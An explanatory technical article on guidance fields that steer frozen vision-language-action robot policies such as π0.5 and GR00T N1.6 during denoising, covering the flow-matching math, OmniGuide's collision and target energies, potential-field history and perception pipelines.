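# Guidance fields for steering generalist robot policies at inference time without retraining

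## What is a generalist robot policy, and what does steering it without retraining mean?

A generalist robot policy is a large pretrained model that controls a robot across many tasks. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually improve such a model by training it further. With guidance, a separate program adjusts the movements while the model is generating them, steering them away from obstacles or toward a target without changing the model's weights. When the adjustments come from a function defined over the 3D space around the robot, they form a guidance field.

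A kitchen task shows why someone would want to steer a policy this way. In *OmniGuide* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to turn the spout of a sink. The arm ran on GR00T N1.6, a policy from NVIDIA, inside RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. Without collision guidance, the arm turned the spout in 76% of trials but avoided touching the furniture in only 8%, so in at least 68% of trials it turned the spout and also hit something. RoboCasa counts those trials as successes because its definition of success ignores collisions.

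To train the policy to avoid the cupboards, a person could steer the arm around them a few dozen times and record the movements as training data. But someone would have to repeat this for every kitchen with its cupboards in different places.

### How engineers build and train these models

Most generalist policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build a VLA by adding a part that generates actions to a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text, answers in text, and has already learned from the web what things like sinks and spouts look like. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to a VLM with 3 billion. The action expert is a separate set of weights that handles only the robot's state and movements.

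The training method is imitation learning. People operate robots by remote control, and each recording pairs what the cameras and joint sensors registered with the commands the person gave. Training then adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

maximize the average of log π_θ(A | o, ℓ)

Here A is a short sequence of recorded actions, o is the observation (images plus joint positions), ℓ is the instruction, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to those actions in that situation. The objective has no term for collisions, so a model trained this way avoids a cupboard only to the extent that the human operators avoided similar-looking cupboards.

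Song and colleagues tested guidance on two VLAs, one of which is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained the model for 280,000 steps on a broad mixture of robot recordings and web data, then for 80,000 more to specialize it for housework and add the action expert. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing chores in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, such as other robots and captioned images. The finished model can clean a kitchen that was not in its training data, a task that takes 10 to 15 minutes. It sends target positions to the arms 50 times a second, and simple feedback controllers follow them without trajectory planning or collision detection, so no later module stops a movement that would hit a shelf.

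The other is GR00T N1.6, the model used in the sink trials. It joins a 2-billion-parameter VLM to a 32-layer network that generates actions, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025). NVIDIA pretrained it for 300,000 steps on data that included several thousand hours of new remote-control recordings.

Neither model is still the newest of its kind. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026, trained on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view. In November, Docca (2026) announced GR00T 2 in *Practice Makes Precise*, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) introduced a VLA with 552 billion parameters, well over a hundred times as many as π0.

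### What imitation leaves out

Song and colleagues say VLAs fail in the "last mile": avoiding collisions in 3D, placing things precisely, and handling doors, drawers and other jointed objects. They attribute these failures to gaps in the demonstrations. A policy becomes reliable where demonstrations are dense, but human operators cannot demonstrate every arrangement of every room.

In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe how a robot that reliably sets an object down at the center of a table may hesitate, collide or miss when the target is near the edge. In their account, the robot already has the motor skill, but training tied it to the layouts in which the operators happened to demonstrate it, so a shifted surface or mild clutter puts the robot out of distribution, in a situation unlike its training data.

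Whether this diagnosis is right matters because guidance can alter or select movements that a policy is able to produce, but it cannot supply a skill that the demonstrations never contained. The evidence for the diagnosis is indirect. If guidance rescues a failing task, the policy presumably already had the skill, but if the task still fails, the skill may have been missing or the guidance may have been poor. NVIDIA lists generalization to unfamiliar tasks as an open problem for current VLAs, which suggests that misplaced skills do not explain every failure.

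Human demonstrations also contain flaws, and models copy them. *ACG* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes jerks, pauses and jitter in remote-control recordings. A policy that reproduces them may fumble the grasp and push the object away. Small errors also add up, moving the arm into positions that no demonstration covered.

More varied data does help. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested each in rooms that were new to it. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves. This is strong evidence against the view that imitation has a fixed ceiling. But the scores measured how many steps of a chore the robot completed, not whether it bumped into fewer things on the way, and the sink trials show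 that those two measures can differ widely.

### From noise to an action chunk

Guidance works inside the procedure that generates actions, so the details of that procedure matter.

A VLA usually generates a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the policy generates a new one from the latest images. *PrT-Flow* (2026) traces this scheme to work by Chi and colleagues in 2023. In π0 a chunk holds 50 actions, about a second of movement at the model's top rate. Song and colleagues set up π0.5 with chunks of 15 actions and executed 8 of them before generating again. Chunks make motion smoother and give errors fewer chances to build up, but the robot acts on slightly old images until the next chunk arrives.

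The chunk begins as random numbers, or noise, which the model turns into usable movements through a series of small corrections called denoising. Image generators work the same way, with pixels in place of joint commands. Starting from noise lets the model produce varied movements. If some operators reached around a bottle on the left and others on the right, different random starts can lead to either route, whereas a model that predicted the average movement would drive the gripper into the bottle.

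There are two closely related ways to denoise a chunk. In a diffusion policy, the network estimates the noise in the current chunk. The sampler removes part of that noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. A flow-matching policy instead learns a velocity field, which gives the direction to move the noisy chunk at each step. The standard version adds no randomness after the starting noise.

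To train a flow-matching policy, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε to get A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network receives the blend, the observation and the instruction, and training pushes its output toward A − ε, the vector from the noise to the demonstration.

When the robot is running there is no demonstration to aim at, only noise and the trained network. The policy generates a chunk by repeating one update:

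A(τ+δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

A(τ) is the partly denoised chunk at denoising time τ, which is not clock time. The velocity field v is the network's output. The observation o includes the camera images, the joint positions and, in this shorthand, the instruction. With a step size δ of 0.1, as in π0, ten updates take the chunk from noise at τ = 0 to finished actions at τ = 1. Park and colleagues used sixteen steps with GR00T N1, an earlier NVIDIA model, and *ScaleVLA* needs only four.

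If a chunk is a single number, the noise is −0.8, and the right action is 0.4, then the ideal velocity is 1.2 and each of the ten steps adds 0.12. A real network's velocity changes between steps. Early on, the chunk is nearly all noise and many movements are consistent with it, so the network outputs something close to their average direction. As τ grows, fewer movements fit, and the chunk settles on one of them.

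The papers use inconsistent signs in these formulas. Both papers by Black and colleagues write the training target as noise minus action, which would send the update above in the wrong direction. Park and colleagues and *ScaleVLA* write it as action minus noise, which is consistent with the update. Liu and colleagues also reverse denoising time, so it runs from 1 for noise to 0 for finished actions.

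Intervening during denoising takes less computation in these models because the large VLM part has to process the images only once per chunk. π0 stores the results and, at each denoising step, reruns only the computation for the action tokens, mostly in the small action expert.

### What retraining costs, and what "frozen" means

Retraining the policy for the sink would take demonstrations and computing time. Before testing GR00T N1, Park and colleagues trained it on 100 demonstrations per task in simulation, and on 40 or 50 for each of two tasks with a real arm, for 60,000 iterations. The retrained model still succeeded in only 32.6% of trials on RoboCasa's 24 kitchen tasks. NVIDIA typically runs 10,000 to 30,000 steps to fit N1.6 to a task, and warns that the model needs careful tuning to prevent overfitting, where a model memorizes a small dataset and does worse outside it.

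Training on a narrow set of new examples can also overwrite the model's older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Song and colleagues cite both this problem and the computation required as reasons to leave the weights unchanged. One of NVIDIA's precautions against overfitting is to mix the original pretraining data into the later training, which requires access to that data.

Retraining has become easier, though, which weakens the argument for avoiding it. GR00T 2 completed 40% of 50 unfamiliar tasks with no extra training and 95% after five demonstrations of each, under three minutes of data, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Google DeepMind (2026) adapts its on-device VLA to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers fine-tuning as a service,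 in which customers upload recordings and the company supplies the computers. The company still describes a loop of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next. Five demonstrations may teach a robot to turn a spout, but they are a poor way to tell it that someone has just left a glass beside the sink.

A temporary, local fact like that is the better case for steering a frozen policy, meaning one whose weights do not change. Freezing rules out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the policy itself during steering, but the policy can be trained beforehand. Park and colleagues, for example, applied their guidance to models that they had just fine-tuned. A method that freezes the policy is also not always training-free, since some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey train a second network to score or correct the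 policy's actions. Steering the denoising requires access to the velocity at every step, which a hosted service that returns only finished actions would not provide.

### Where guidance came from, and where it can act

The method began with pictures. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced classifier guidance for diffusion models that generate images. Alongside the generator they used a classifier that could recognize, say, a dog in a noisy image. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient shows which small change to the image would make "dog" more probable, and the sampler adds some of that change. The justification is Bayes' rule in gradient form:

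∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the noisy image and y is the label. The generator supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second, so the same generator can work with a new classifier without retraining.

In 2022, Michael Janner and colleagues applied the idea to planning, using a diffusion model that generated whole trajectories and replacing the classifier with a predicted reward. Robot policies that denoise their actions can use guidance in the same way, but they need a replacement for the label, because no ready-made classifier identifies movements that suit a particular instruction in a particular kitchen. Liu and colleagues have a VLM write a scoring function for each scene, while Song and colleagues define an energy over 3D space that is low for wanted movements and high for unwanted ones. In both cases, the gradient of the function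 adjusts the velocity in the update above. Classifier-free guidance, a later variant from image generation, needs no second model because it compares the generator's output with and without the prompt. Park and colleagues report that this often makes VLAs unstable, since small changes in wording can greatly alter the distribution of actions.

The denoising steps are one of four places where an engineer can influence a frozen policy:

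- Its inputs or internal activations: rewording the instruction, for example, or altering what passes between the network's layers.
- The starting noise: choosing a random start that tends to lead to a better chunk.
- The denoising steps: adding a push to the velocity while the chunk takes shape, as guidance fields do.
- The finished action: ranking several complete chunks and keeping the best, or correcting one before the robot carries it out.

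Some methods use more than one of these approaches. Park and colleagues disrupt the network's attention to produce a jerky velocity, then steer the denoising away from it. OmniGuide steers the denoising and can also pick the most promising of several random starts.

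## How does a guidance field change the robot's actions?

OmniGuide, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania released in March 2026 and revised in November, adds a calculation to every denoising step. The calculation predicts where the unfinished action chunk would take the robot and scores that path with an energy, where lower is better. It then finds the small change to the chunk that would lower the score fastest, and the sampler adds a multiple of that change to the policy's own velocity. Song and colleagues write the guided update as

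A(τ+δ) = A(τ) + δ · (v − λ · clip(∇L, α))

When λ is zero, this is the ordinary flow-matching update. The gradient ∇L of the energy L lists how fast the energy rises as each number in the noisy chunk increases, so subtracting the gradient moves the chunk toward lower energy. The guidance strength λ weights this push relative to the policy's velocity v, and α caps the size of the gradient.

### One denoising step

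At each step, the program does the following:

1. It runs the policy's network to get v, then forms the clean estimate, the policy's best guess at the finished chunk: Ã = A(τ) + (1 − τ)v.
2. If the policy works in a latent space (a compressed code that the network learned), it decodes Ã into movements.
3. It feeds the movements into a differentiable model of the robot, which returns the 3D positions X of chosen points on the robot at each future moment.
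4. It computes the energy L(X).
5. It works backward from the energy to the noisy chunk with the chain rule, which gives ∇L.
6. It clips the gradient, multiplies it by λ, subtracts the result from v and takes the step.

The clean estimate is an extrapolation from denoising time τ that assumes v stays constant over the remaining interval, 1 − τ. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* that the result is what the sampler would produce if it covered the remaining time in one step.

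The second step is necessary only for some policies. π0.5 generates joint-space actions, so its clean estimate can go directly into the robot model. GR00T N1.6 denoises a latent code, and a decoder turns it into small changes in the gripper's position and orientation.

For joint angles, the robot model is forward kinematics, the geometry that gives the position of each part of an arm from the angles of its joints. For GR00T N1.6 in the RoboCasa simulator, Song and colleagues add up the predicted displacements instead:

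x(i) = x(i−1) + γ · Δx(i)

Here x(i) is the gripper's position after action i, Δx(i) is the displacement that the policy commands, and γ converts commands into distances. The values of γ, estimated from the simulator, are 0.011, 0.011 and 0.02 along the three axes, so a command of 1 along the first axis moves the predicted gripper 1.1 cm. Each position includes every displacement up to that point. A near miss predicted at the tenth position therefore produces a gradient for each of the first ten actions, and the guided path starts to bend well before it reaches the obstacle.

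The tracked points, which Song and colleagues call "probe points", are points or coordinate frames rigidly attached to the robot, such as at the end of the arm. Nothing else about the robot affects the energy. One probe point on the gripper is enough to pull it toward a cup. Keeping a whole arm off a shelf requires probe points along every part that could hit the shelf, because the field doesn't push on an elbow that has no probe point.

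The policy's output limits which points the model can track. Joint angles determine the position of the entire arm, but gripper displacements determine only the gripper's position, because a seven-joint arm can hold its gripper in the same pose with the elbow in many places. This difference matters for the collision results because Song and colleagues counted contact between any part of the robot's body and the furniture as a collision in the simulated trials.

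The backward pass in step 5 computes a gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but here the gradient changes the chunk instead of the weights. Running the pass through the robot model, the decoder if there is one, and the policy's network adds processing time to every step.

Clipping is necessary because some energies become very steep. If the energy is the negative logarithm of the distance to an obstacle, the size of its gradient is one divided by that distance in meters, which is 20 at 5 cm, 100 at 1 cm and 1,000 at 1 mm. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the gradient at 1 mm would move the gripper one meter in one denoising step. A cap of α = 20 would limit the shift to 2 cm. Clipping each component of the gradient separately can also change the direction of the push. For example, a gradient of (30, 5) clipped at 10 becomes (10, 5), which points more toward the second axis.

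### Why the energy uses the clean estimate and 3D positions

Halfway through denoising, a chunk is part movement and part noise. If the program fed it directly into the robot model, the modeled arm would jerk about at random, and we could learn little from its distance to a shelf about the movement the robot will carry out. The requirement applies to the finished movement, so the program evaluates the energy on the best available guess at that movement. This guess can be poor early in denoising.

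Using 3D positions keeps the energy simple. A shelf is a box in 3D space, but the joint angles at which a seven-joint arm touches that box form a complicated shape that changes from robot to robot. Depth cameras and hand trackers also produce 3D positions, so the energy can use their output directly. The same energy can steer both π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 because the decoder and the robot model account for the differences between them.

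### A worked step

Suppose a gripper moves along a line toward an obstacle whose surface is at 0.45 m, and the chunk is a single number, the gripper's final position. Denoising has reached τ = 0.5 with a step size of δ = 0.1. The noisy value A is 0.20 m and the network's velocity v is 0.40. The energy is −log(distance to the obstacle), λ is 0.01, and there is no clipping. For simplicity, the example ignores the derivative through the network and treats a change in A as an equal change in the clean estimate.

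- The clean estimate is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40 m, which is 0.05 m from the obstacle.
- The energy's gradient is 1/0.05 = 20.
- The guided velocity is 0.40 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.
- The new value of A is 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.22 m. Without guidance it would be 0.24 m.
- If v is unchanged, the next clean estimate is 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.38 m. Without guidance it would still be 0.40 m.

One step has moved the predicted endpoint 2 cm farther from the obstacle. Using the clean estimate made the energy gradient larger. At the noisy value of 0.20 m, which is 25 cm from the obstacle, the gradient would have been only 4.

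If v stays at 0.40 for the four remaining steps, the push weakens as the gap widens, and the gripper finishes at about 0.33 m, or 12 cm from the obstacle instead of 5 cm.

A real network computes a new v at every step, though, and may undo the push. Suppose that every demonstration in this situation ended at exactly 0.40 m. An ideal network would then raise v after each push to bring the gripper back toward 0.40 m. Only the final push would affect the result, because no step follows to correct it, and the gripper would finish at 0.38 m. If the program also included the derivative through the network, the gradient would be zero and even the final push would have no effect, because no change to the noisy value could alter the clean estimate.

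### Where the update comes from

The update is an approximate form of Bayes' rule. Let y stand for a requirement such as "the arm touches nothing", and define the energy of a finished chunk as L(A) = −log p(y | A). Chunks that meet the requirement then have the distribution

p(A | y) ∝ p(A) · exp(−L(A))

The policy supplies p(A), the probability of each movement before the requirement is applied. If the policy passes a bottle on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and the energy is 3 for the left route and 0 for the right, the weights become 0.7 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.035 for the left and 0.3 for the right. This gives the right route a probability of about 90%. A route that the policy never takes has p(A) = 0, so its probability stays zero however low its energy is.

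Sampling from this distribution by denoising requires its gradient at each noise level, which splits into two terms as in classifier guidance:

∇ log p(A(τ) | y) = ∇ log p(A(τ)) + ∇ log p(y | A(τ))

The first term on the right is the score, which points in the direction that increases the noisy chunk's probability fastest. A flow-matching network outputs a velocity instead, so the derivation needs a formula relating the two.

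Take the path A(τ) = (1 − τ)A0 + τA1, where A0 is standard Gaussian noise and A1 is a finished chunk. Training makes the velocity equal to the average of A1 − A0 over all the pairs that could have produced the noisy chunk A. Solving the path for the noise gives A0 = (A − τA1)/(1 − τ), and therefore A1 − A0 = (A1 − A)/(1 − τ). Taking the average replaces A1 with its mean given A, which is the clean estimate Ã:

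v = (Ã − A)/(1 − τ)

*Flow-Direct* (2026) contains the same result, and rearranging it gives the formula in step 1, Ã = A + (1 − τ)v.

The score follows from the noise. For a known A1, the noisy chunk has a Gaussian distribution with mean τA1 and variance (1 − τ)². The gradient of its log density is −(A − τA1)/(1 − τ)², and averaging over A1 gives

∇ log p(A) = (τÃ − A)/(1 − τ)²

Solving this equation for Ã and putting the result into the formula for v produces the relation:

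v = A/τ + ((1 − τ)/τ) · ∇ log p(A)

The equations that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Bandwidth Distribution Matching Distillation*, derive for this path lead to the same relation. It also holds for chunks that meet the requirement, because they follow the same path from noise. Substituting Bayes' rule for the score then gives the exact guided velocity:

v(A | y) = v(A) + ((1 − τ)/τ) · ∇ log p(y | A)

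Three changes turn this into OmniGuide's update. Computing p(y | A) for a noisy chunk means averaging over every finished chunk it could become, which takes a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues use the energy of the single clean estimate instead. According to Feng and colleagues, the error is small when the energy varies gently or when the noisy chunk already almost determines the finished one. Song and colleagues also replace the factor (1 − τ)/τ with a constant λ and clip the gradient.

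The March version of OmniGuide gives a different velocity-score relation, v = −A/(1 − τ) + (τ/(1 − τ)) · ∇ log p(A), which does not match the path in the same paper. To check, suppose every finished chunk is zero. At τ = 0.5, a noisy value of 1 must have come from noise of 2, so the velocity is −2. The score is −1/0.25 = −4. The relation derived above gives the correct velocity, 2 − 4 = −2, while the printed one gives −2 − 4 = −6.

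The mistake probably came from mixing two conventions for denoising time. *FlowCPO* (2026) runs time the other way, from data at 0 to noise at 1, and its relation differs from the printed formula only in the sign of the score term. The printed formula would imply a factor that grows during denoising when it should shrink. But the algorithm replaces that factor with a constant λ, so the mistake does not affect the robot's movements.

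### What a constant strength changes

The exact factor (1 − τ)/τ falls from infinity at τ = 0 to 9 at τ = 0.1, 1 at τ = 0.5, and 0.11 at τ = 0.9. Song and colleagues say they use a constant instead for stability.

Experiments with a related method support that concern. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used guidance on π0.5 to make each new chunk agree with the one the robot was already carrying out. Their guidance weight contains the factor (1 − τ)/τ, which is infinite at the first step, so they had to cap the weight. They used five denoising steps, whereas image restoration often uses around 100, and with so few steps a high cap made the chunks diverge. Higher caps also produced jerkier movements, and they settled on a cap of 5.

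Their weight varies below the cap, from high values at both ends of denoising to 2 at the midpoint. *Smoother Action Chunking Flow Policy via Prior-Corrected Orthogonal Trust-Region Guidance* (2026) criticizes this schedule for being weakest during the middle steps, which often shape the action.

A constant λ does not produce a constant push, however. The chain rule in step 5 multiplies the energy's gradient by the derivative of the clean estimate with respect to the noisy chunk. Feng and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise, this derivative is proportional to the policy's remaining uncertainty about the finished chunk. On this path,

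∂Ã/∂A = (τ/(1 − τ)²) · Σ

where Σ is the covariance of the finished chunks that are still possible given A. The push is therefore largest in directions where the policy's movements vary, and it disappears in directions where they do not. This is why it vanished in the example in which every demonstration ended at 0.40 m.

The derivative also changes during denoising. In the simplest case, the finished action is one number with a standard Gaussian distribution and the network is ideal. The derivative is then τ/(τ² + (1 − τ)²), which gives these values:

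| τ | Exact factor (1 − τ)/τ | Derivative ∂Ã/∂A | Push with the exact factor | Push with a constant factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.00 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

The last two columns show the push for an energy whose gradient at the clean estimate is 1. With the exact factor, the push is strong in the first half of denoising and then fades. The factor is infinite at τ = 0, but in this ideal case the derivative there is zero and the product of the two stays finite. With a constant factor, most of the guidance arrives late, when the chunk has largely settled on a route. A real policy's derivatives will differ from these, but the early ones should still be small, since nearly pure noise contains little information about the finished chunk.

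Song and colleagues cite FlowChef, an image-generation method by Maitreya Patel and colleagues, as a precedent for using a constant weight. But FlowChef's update rule, as given in *Inference-time Trajectory Optimization for Structure-Preserving Manga Image Editing* (2026), leaves out the derivative through the network, so a constant weight applies the energy's gradient equally at every step. OmniGuide keeps that derivative, which makes the guidance stronger in the late steps when the weight is constant.

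Leaving out the derivative would reduce the computation needed for guidance, but would probably make guidance less effective. Feng and colleagues compared guidance with and without the derivative on simulated locomotion tasks, using flow-matching models as planners. Keeping the derivative raised the average score by 8.0 points, on a scale where 100 is an expert's performance. When the derivative is left out, they recommend a guidance weight that decreases during denoising. Their planners were not VLAs, so the size of the difference may not carry over to VLAs.

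In practice, engineers tune λ for each field. Song and colleagues used 0.02 for avoiding collisions and 5.0 for attraction to a target in RoboCasa. λ also compensates for the scale of each energy, so the 250-fold difference does not measure the relative importance of the two goals. When both fields are active, the sampler adds their weighted gradients. Because of the tuned constants and clipping, the guided chunks do not exactly follow the distribution p(A) · exp(−L(A)), even if the policy has learned p(A) perfectly.

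### Choosing the starting noise

Pushing a half-formed chunk may not be enough to move it from one route to another. If the chunk is heading left around a bottle and would clip the bottle's edge, the gradient usually points further left, even when the right side is wide open. OmniGuide's optional first stage can help by choosing a better random start:

1. Draw N samples of random noise.
2. Denoise each one roughly, using only a few steps.
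3. Compute the energy of each rough chunk and keep the noise that led to the lowest.

The program then denoises the chosen noise again, with guidance at every step.

Song and colleagues say this stage approximates drawing the initial noise A0 with probability proportional to p(A0) · exp(−L(A1)/T), where A1 is the chunk it leads to and T is a temperature. They write T as α, which they also use for the clipping limit. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the noise with the lowest energy, which corresponds to keeping only the best of the N samples.

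The benefit of drawing more samples depends on how often the policy already produces a safe route. If 30% of random starts lead to a safe route, four samples include at least one such start 76% of the time, and eight samples do so 94% of the time. If no start leads to a safe route, drawing more samples does not help, but a push during denoising might still bend an unsafe route enough to make it safe.

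Selecting chunks by collision energy alone could also make the robot hesitate instead of making progress on the task. The energy is low for any chunk that keeps the robot away from obstacles, including one in which the arm barely moves.

Song and colleagues tested the two stages separately and together, using GR00T N1.6 in RoboCasa. Choosing the noise improved success by 8% and reduced collisions by 18%, so any extra hesitation did not outweigh the benefit. Guidance during denoising improved success by 20% and reduced collisions by 34%. Together, the two stages improved success by 26% and reduced collisions by 46%, slightly less than the sums of their separate effects. The simulator supplied exact depth and object positions, so these results do not include the effect of perception errors.

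Song and colleagues report 50 independent trials for their simulation experiments. If the gains are percentage points and each rate comes from 50 trials, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as large as 10 points. Denoising guidance reduced collisions by 34 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and raised success by 20 points, which is about two standard errors. The evidence for the first stage is weaker. Adding it to denoising guidance raised success by another 6 points and reduced collisions by another 12, differences too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 50 trials.

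## How are obstacles, targets and demonstrations turned into fields?

OmniGuide steers denoising with the gradient of an energy function over 3D space. Song and colleagues build this function from the locations of the obstacles and the target, and from the path a person or planner took. Their method descends from a technique roboticists developed in the 1980s.

### Artificial potential fields

At that time, most collision-avoidance programs planned a complete path before the robot moved, and replanning took far longer than the robot needed to respond. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, put obstacle avoidance into the fast, low-level controller instead. He treated the arm as if it moved through a field of forces, with the goal attracting the gripper and the obstacles repelling the arm. The forces come from two potentials:

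attraction: U = ½k · |x − x_goal|²

repulsion: U = ½η · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ ≤ ρ₀, otherwise 0

Here x is the gripper's position, ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the range of the repulsion, and k and η set the strengths. The force is the negative gradient of the potential. The repulsion grows without limit near the surface and fades smoothly to zero at ρ₀. Khatib applied the repulsion to chosen points on the arm, as OmniGuide does with its probe points, and summed the forces from all obstacles. He ran the method on an industrial arm with a controller that updated 225 times a second, using a camera to track moving obstacles.

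His forces drove the motors directly, whereas a guidance field changes planned positions while the policy is still generating them, so the policy still decides how to grasp a cup or turn a handle. A field of attraction and repulsion cannot specify those actions.

Khatib also described the method's main weakness. In clutter, attraction and repulsion can cancel at a point short of the goal, and the robot settles there. Such a point is a local minimum, where any small movement raises the energy even though the energy is lower elsewhere. He suggested having a slower planner choose intermediate goals and using the field only to move between them.

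Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described more problems with potential fields after experiments with a 125 kg mobile robot. Besides getting trapped in dead ends, a robot may turn away from a doorway because the repulsive forces from its two sides combine to push the robot back. It may also swing from side to side near obstacles. In a narrow corridor, a small protrusion in one wall set off swings that ended in a collision. Their analysis showed that higher speeds and longer delays make these oscillations more likely, so the problem may not appear in slow robots or simulations. They abandoned potential fields altogether.

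*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes fields whose value at any free point equals the average of the values around it, so they cannot have a local minimum in free space. But the method assumes a known environment, and its guarantee applies only to a single moving point. On an arm with several probe points, the pushes on different points can still cancel.

### From camera images to repulsion

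To repel the robot from obstacles, the program needs the distance from any point to the nearest surface. On the real robot, Song and colleagues use cameras to the left, right and above. VGGT, a neural network that reconstructs scenes from ordinary images, assigns a 3D position to each pixel, and these positions form a point cloud.

VGGT recovers the shape of the scene but not its absolute size. To fix the scale, the program compares the known distance between two cameras with the distance in the reconstruction. If the cameras are 0.90 m apart and VGGT places them 0.60 units apart, the program multiplies every depth by 1.5. An error in this factor moves every surface, so a 2% error would put a shelf one meter from the camera 2 cm out of place.

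The program then does the following:

1. It removes the robot. A simulator draws the arm in its current pose as each camera would show it, and the program deletes the points that the drawing covers. Otherwise the arm would repel itself.
2. It removes the objects that the robot has to touch. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each point matches the instruction, and the program deletes the best matches.
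3. It divides the space into small cells and marks those that contain remaining points. This is an occupancy grid.
4. It computes the distance D(x) from each cell to the nearest marked cell and interpolates between cells.

Song and colleagues then assume that the probability of a position being safe is proportional to D(x) within a barrier distance of 0.15 m. The energy is the negative logarithm of that probability:

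L(x) = −log D(x) + constant

The resulting push has size 1/D(x) and points away from the nearest surface. The assumption about safety is mainly a convenient way to get a push that grows near contact. Unlike Khatib's repulsion, this push does not fade to zero at the edge of its range. If the program applies it only within 15 cm of a surface, a point that crosses that boundary suddenly receives a push of 6.7.

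In principle, D is a signed distance, positive outside an object and negative inside. But cameras measure only visible surfaces, so a solid box appears in the grid as a thin, hollow shell. Song and colleagues note that negative distances are therefore rare. As a result, if a predicted position lies 3 cm behind the front of a deep box, the formula pushes it away from the front, which is the nearest surface, and further into the box.

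### When the filter removes the wrong points

For the instruction "put the banana in the purple bowl", Song and colleagues show a point cloud from which the filter has correctly removed both objects. They say it deletes the "top 95% percentile" of CLIP scores, which presumably means the highest-scoring 5% of points. A fixed share cannot suit every scene. In a cloud of 100,000 points, the filter would delete 5,000. If the banana and bowl account for only 2,000 points, it would also delete at least 3,000 from something else, perhaps a second bowl. If they account for 8,000, at least 3,000 of their points would remain as obstacles.

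Deleting an obstacle from the map removes its protection and can also make the field push the gripper toward it. Suppose a jar is 5 cm to the gripper's left and a shelf is 10 cm to its right. With a correct map, the jar is the nearest surface, so the field pushes the gripper right with a strength of 20. If the filter deletes the jar, the shelf becomes the nearest surface, and the field pushes the gripper left, toward the jar, with a strength of 10.

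Failing to delete the target has the opposite effect, because the object the robot should grasp then repels it. With the pull described in the next section, a width of σ = 0.1 m and equal weights, the gripper would stall 10 cm from the object. If the pull had 100 times the weight, it would stall at 1 cm, still too far to close its fingers around many objects.

Even a correct deletion can lead to a collision. When the robot picks up a long spoon, the filter removes the spoon from the obstacles, but no probe point on the robot represents the spoon's far end, so the field would not stop that end from striking a cupboard. Khatib handled this by lengthening the arm's last link in the model to include whatever it was carrying. Here, an extra probe point on the spoon would have the same effect.

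### From a pixel to a pull

To find a target, Song and colleagues give the camera image and instruction to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM from Google. The VLM first lists the image coordinates of everything that might be relevant to the task. The program then highlights each candidate, has the VLM check whether it is relevant, and keeps one point. VGGT's reconstruction supplies the 3D position x* of that point.

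When a pixel is lifted into 3D, its distance from the camera's axis is its offset from the image center times its depth, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 140 pixels right of center at a depth of 1 m is 20 cm to the right of the axis. If the VLM points just past the object's edge, the measured depth may be that of the wall behind it. If the wall is at a depth of 1.5 m, nearly the same pixel gives a target half a meter too far away and 10 cm too far to the right.

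In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured how much imperfect pointing lowers the success rate of a related method, which steers π0.5 toward a 3D target by adding learned offsets inside its network. On 62 difficult simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 20.3% of trials with exact targets from the simulator, 17.1% with targets from a VLM called Molmo, and 5.0% with the policy alone. The VLM's targets therefore kept most of the benefit. These tests used the simulator's depth, so the comparison doesn't include reconstruction errors.

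OmniGuide treats the probability that the gripper is in the right place as a Gaussian centered on x*. Its negative logarithm is a quadratic energy:

L(x) = |x − x*|² / (2σ²) + constant

The pull is (x* − x)/σ², so it grows with distance, like a spring's. With σ = 0.1 m, it is 60 at a distance of 60 cm, 5 at 5 cm, and zero at the target. The policy therefore has most control during the grasp. Khatib found a spring-like pull inadequate for long movements and capped the speed it could command. OmniGuide addresses the same problem by clipping the gradient.

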